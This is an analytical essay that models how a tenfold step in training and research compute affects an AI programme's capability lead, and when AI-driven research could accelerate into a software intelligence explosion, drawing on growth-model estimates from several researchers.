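Now multiply E by ten at date T, and let it keep growing by a factor of g a year afterwards. On the first day A hasn't changed, so its growth rate jumps by a factor of 10^λ. Then A pulls ahead of its baseline path, the remaining ideas are harder, and growth slows. The extra speed disappears once A^β is 10^λ times its baseline value, which happens when A itself is 10^(λ/β) times higher. From then on, methods improve at the old rate from a permanently higher level. If m is the ratio of A to its baseline value t years after the step, then

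m^β = 10^λ − (10^λ − 1) × g^(−λt)

The table uses growth of 4.5x a year and λ/β = 0.95, the estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use. It takes λ = 0.5 from Gan, who assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. In the last column, the programme's final runs are also ten times as big as the baseline's.

| Time since the step | Growth rate of methods compared with the baseline | Methods compared with the baseline | Lead |
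|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 times | the same | 9 months |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.7 times better | 13 months |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 4.3 times better | 15 months |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 6.5 times better | 17 months |
| 3 years | 1.1 times | 7.7 times better | 18 months |
| Eventually | the same | 8.9 times better | 18 months |

With λ = 1, the lead would reach 16 months after only half a year, which is too fast to believe. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that the Jones model puts no limit on parallel research, although real researchers have to wait for experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The gains would probably arrive later than in the table, but the model still gives a one-off lead.

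### How the eighteen months comes back

The lead in the last row is the usual eighteen-month answer. On the baseline, the logarithm of effective compute grows each year by

log(g) + (λ/β) × log(g) = (1 + λ/β) × log(g)

where the first term comes from bigger final runs and the second from better methods. The step eventually adds (1 + λ/β) × log(10). Dividing the second by the first cancels the factor (1 + λ/β) and leaves

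L = log(10) / log(g)

This is the formula for years of compute growth, but it now measures a lead in capability. The lead doesn't depend on how strongly research compute affects methods, since the same effect speeds up the baseline. Eighteen months can therefore be the right figure for the lead, provided that research compute rises tenfold along with the final run, that progress depends on compute alone, and that the programme then matches the baseline's growth for two or three years. The figure is too high for the day the programme finishes its big run, because it includes methods that its researchers haven't found yet.

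The time horizon gives a similar estimate. With an elasticity of 0.454, the full gain multiplies the horizon by 10^(0.454 × 1.95), or 7.7 times. That is 2.9 doublings, or a little over 20 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months. The estimate is above 18 months because, with these inputs and compute growing 4.5x a year, the model implies a doubling time of about 6.2 months, which is shorter than seven.

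Researchers' labour matters too, and a step in compute doesn't multiply it. If compute supplies a share s of the research input, tenfold research compute improves methods by a factor of 10^(s × λ/β). The value of s is in dispute, apparently by accident. Whitfill and colleagues give labour two thirds of the input and cite Ho and Whitfill for it. But Ho and Whitfill give the two thirds to compute, because they think AI companies spend 59 to 75 per cent of their research money on it. I think the second version is right, since the estimate of 0.95 also depends on it. Ho and Whitfill divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency, 1.1 a year in natural logarithms, by a weighted average of OpenAI's growth in compute (1.3) and in staff (0.85):

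1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.95

| What the step enlarges | Gain in methods | Rise in time horizon | Lead if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | none | 2.8 times | 10.6 months | 6.0 months |
| Final run and research compute, both tenfold; labour is two thirds of the input | 2.1 times | 4.0 times | 13.9 months | 7.9 months |
| The same; compute is two thirds | 4.3 times | 5.5 times | 17.3 months | 9.9 months |
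| The same; compute is the whole input | 8.9 times | 7.7 times | 20.6 months | 11.8 months |
| Final run tenfold, research compute 2.8 times; compute is two thirds | 1.9 times | 3.8 times | 13.6 months | 7.7 months |

A merger could plausibly reach the last row, which has about 2.8 times the largest lab's compute for experiments. The lead then grows from 10–11 months to about 14 as the extra experiments produce results. If the merger also gave the programme 2.8 times as many useful researchers, the split between labour and compute would no longer matter and the lead would reach 15 months.

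### What could make the acceleration last

In this model, the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast research compute grows, not on how much there is. To stay faster than the baseline, a programme would have to keep expanding its stock of chips at a faster rate than the baseline does, and pooling makes that harder. If its compute grew 2.5x a year instead of 4.5x, its capability would eventually grow at about 61 per cent of the baseline's speed. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would halve the growth of time horizons, or cut it by about 45 per cent if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year.

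The other possibility is that AI systems do enough of the research to keep speeding it up by themselves. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out on purpose, because they assume that compute is what limits research. To include it, suppose that AI systems replace the researchers and that better methods increase the amount of AI labour in proportion to A. With the number of chips fixed, labour as the only input, and research effort again raised to the power λ, the growth rate of A is proportional to

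A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is below 1, growth slows as A rises, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows. If it is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. People call this a software intelligence explosion.

Estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill's calculation from OpenAI's inputs gives 0.95. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers instead, their central estimate for language models was 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Both methods miss some of the effort. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from image recognition, for example, and OpenAI's inputs leave out academic research. Since academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, including them might raise the 0.95 estimate.

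But AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. If compute supplies two thirds of the research input and stays fixed, extra AI labour acts only through the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a formula in which labour and compute substitute for each other even less easily. With its moderate setting, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster.

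Nobody knows how well labour can replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and is zero when neither input can replace the other and above 1 when they replace each other easily. Tadepalli quotes two estimates from the same work by Whitfill and Wu. They get 2.58 when they count all research compute, but a value indistinguishable from zero when they count only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

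### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli replaces the single stock of AI labour with two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks, so raising it is like adding AI researchers. Both matter because research tasks depend on one another. Efficiency gains alone leave the pace of research limited by the tasks that still need people. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows.

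Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share of tasks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

All growth rates are in natural logarithms. σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The first ratio is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of research yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, which is barely enough for a lasting speedup.

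Calculating the second ratio requires the share of research that only people can do, which nobody has measured directly. Tadepalli estimates it from time horizons. In METR's timed tasks, the hours of work are distributed across task lengths so that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. Tadepalli uses the fast doubling time since 2023, 131 days, attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software, and counts only that share because compute would be fixed in an intelligence explosion. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, far above the model's threshold.

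| Result of 200,000 simulations | Share |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates by itself | 49% |
| Only the capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The simulations draw each input from the range of published estimates. In 95 per cent of them, the efficiency returns fall between 0.45 and 2.52 and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. The model produces an intelligence explosion in 49 per cent of draws, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of one happening. The more reliable result is that efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth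 with the fastest.

Small modelling choices can move the efficiency returns across the threshold. Tadepalli counts only staff as research input. If experiment compute also counts, research input has grown by about 1.15 log units a year instead of 0.86, and the returns drop to 0.80. Dropping the lowest of the four measurements behind the 0.92 raises the returns to about 1.26. The model also leaves out experiments and training runs, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop the acceleration. Tadepalli describes it as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, not as a full account of what compute does.

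If the central estimate is right, the acceleration would be small. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.07, an increase of about 5 per cent.

Neither condition depends on the amount of compute, so in Tadepalli's model a tenfold step can't change whether progress slows down or accelerates. It can only make the slowdown or acceleration come sooner.

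### How strong the loop is now

Tadepalli's conditions describe where research ends up as AI keeps improving. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop between AI and AI research is strong enough at present. They express its strength as a product of three elasticities, and progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of methods on capability > 1

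They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They set the last term at 6.5 points, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the natural logarithm of training compute. The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

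Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit for engineers was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineers' productivity also overstates the gain in research effort, since much of research is waiting for compute. They conclude that AI progress isn't currently sustaining its own acceleration.

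The calculation is very rough, as they say, and two of its inputs can shift the threshold a lot. A slope of 6.5 means ten times the compute adds 15 points to the index, but models trained with the same recipe at different sizes suggest about 9 points, which would lower the slope to 4. The higher slope comes from a regression across models in general, so it has probably picked up some of the effect of better methods. In the other direction, Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that methods across the whole of training improve tenfold a year. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1, if research input still grew threefold.

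| Algorithmic progress | Threshold with a slope of 6.5 | Threshold with a slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 15% a point | 25% a point |
| 10x a year | 7% a point | 12% a point |

The observed 9 per cent exceeds only one of these four thresholds. Research input may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise all four thresholds. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

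The 9 per cent is an average over about a year and a half, though, and the effect has been getting stronger. If the effect started at zero and rose steadily with each point, an average of 9 per cent would put the latest point at around 17 per cent, above the 15 per cent threshold. With a twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the latest point would be at about 9 per cent. So the evidence against self-sustaining acceleration is weaker for today's models than for the period as a whole, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out such acceleration in the near future.

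They also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. AI systems are best at improvements that a program can check, such as making training code faster. Once those are done, the parts of training that AI can't improve limit the speed of progress. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first gains cheaply but levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors could get a further 1 per cent for roughly $2,500. A programme that spent its extra research compute on more agents might hit the same limit.

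In a slower loop, better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the others, so it could push the total over the threshold when AI research alone would not. It could also give a merged programme the faster compute growth that a lasting acceleration needs. A programme that closed its products to free chips for research would lose this loop and depend on its funders to keep raising the budget.

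### Why the timing of a step could matter

Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli are answering different questions, and both could be right, since the loop could be too weak now but strong enough later. If it is getting stronger as models improve, a tenfold step would reach the threshold about eight months before the baseline would, at the index's recent pace. Each month after that would bring more progress than a month before it.

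Gan's scenario starts when AI systems automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Research becomes ten times as productive over that period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes 3.

Gan's equations also give the effect of a tenfold increase in research compute. If the increase comes at the start, the period shrinks from 18 months to just under 8, and the baseline has covered only about 15 per cent of the distance when the programme with the increase finishes. If it comes at the halfway point, it saves less than two months, but the baseline is still only about 61 per cent of the way when the programme finishes. At the start of the period, the same two months would have covered less than 3 per cent of the distance. A late increase therefore gives a much shorter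 lead in months, but the gap in capability can still be very large.

These numbers come from a scenario that assumes the acceleration, and Gan describes its inputs as illustrative. Gan also places three quarters of the risk of catastrophe in the last three months, so a programme that hurried through them would have less time for safety research when it is needed most.

More compute could also make the loop itself stronger, which Tadepalli's model can't show because it leaves out experiments. In Davidson's formula, with labour and compute starting at equal weight, compute becomes the bottleneck if AI multiplies research labour a hundredfold. A further 1 per cent increase in labour then adds only 0.28 per cent to research effort, down from 0.5. With ten times the research compute, it would add 0.39 per cent. If a shortage of compute were keeping the loop just below the threshold, that increase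 could push it over, at least until labour outgrew compute again.

Training compute could matter in a similar way, because some methods help only in very large runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better methods stop helping beyond a point set by the available training compute. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would reach a limit however good their ideas were, and a bigger final run would raise that limit.

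The step a merger could make is smaller than those in these examples. If research compute were 2.8 times as large from the start of Gan's scenario, the period would take about 13 months instead of 18, and the baseline would be a third of the way through when the programme finished.
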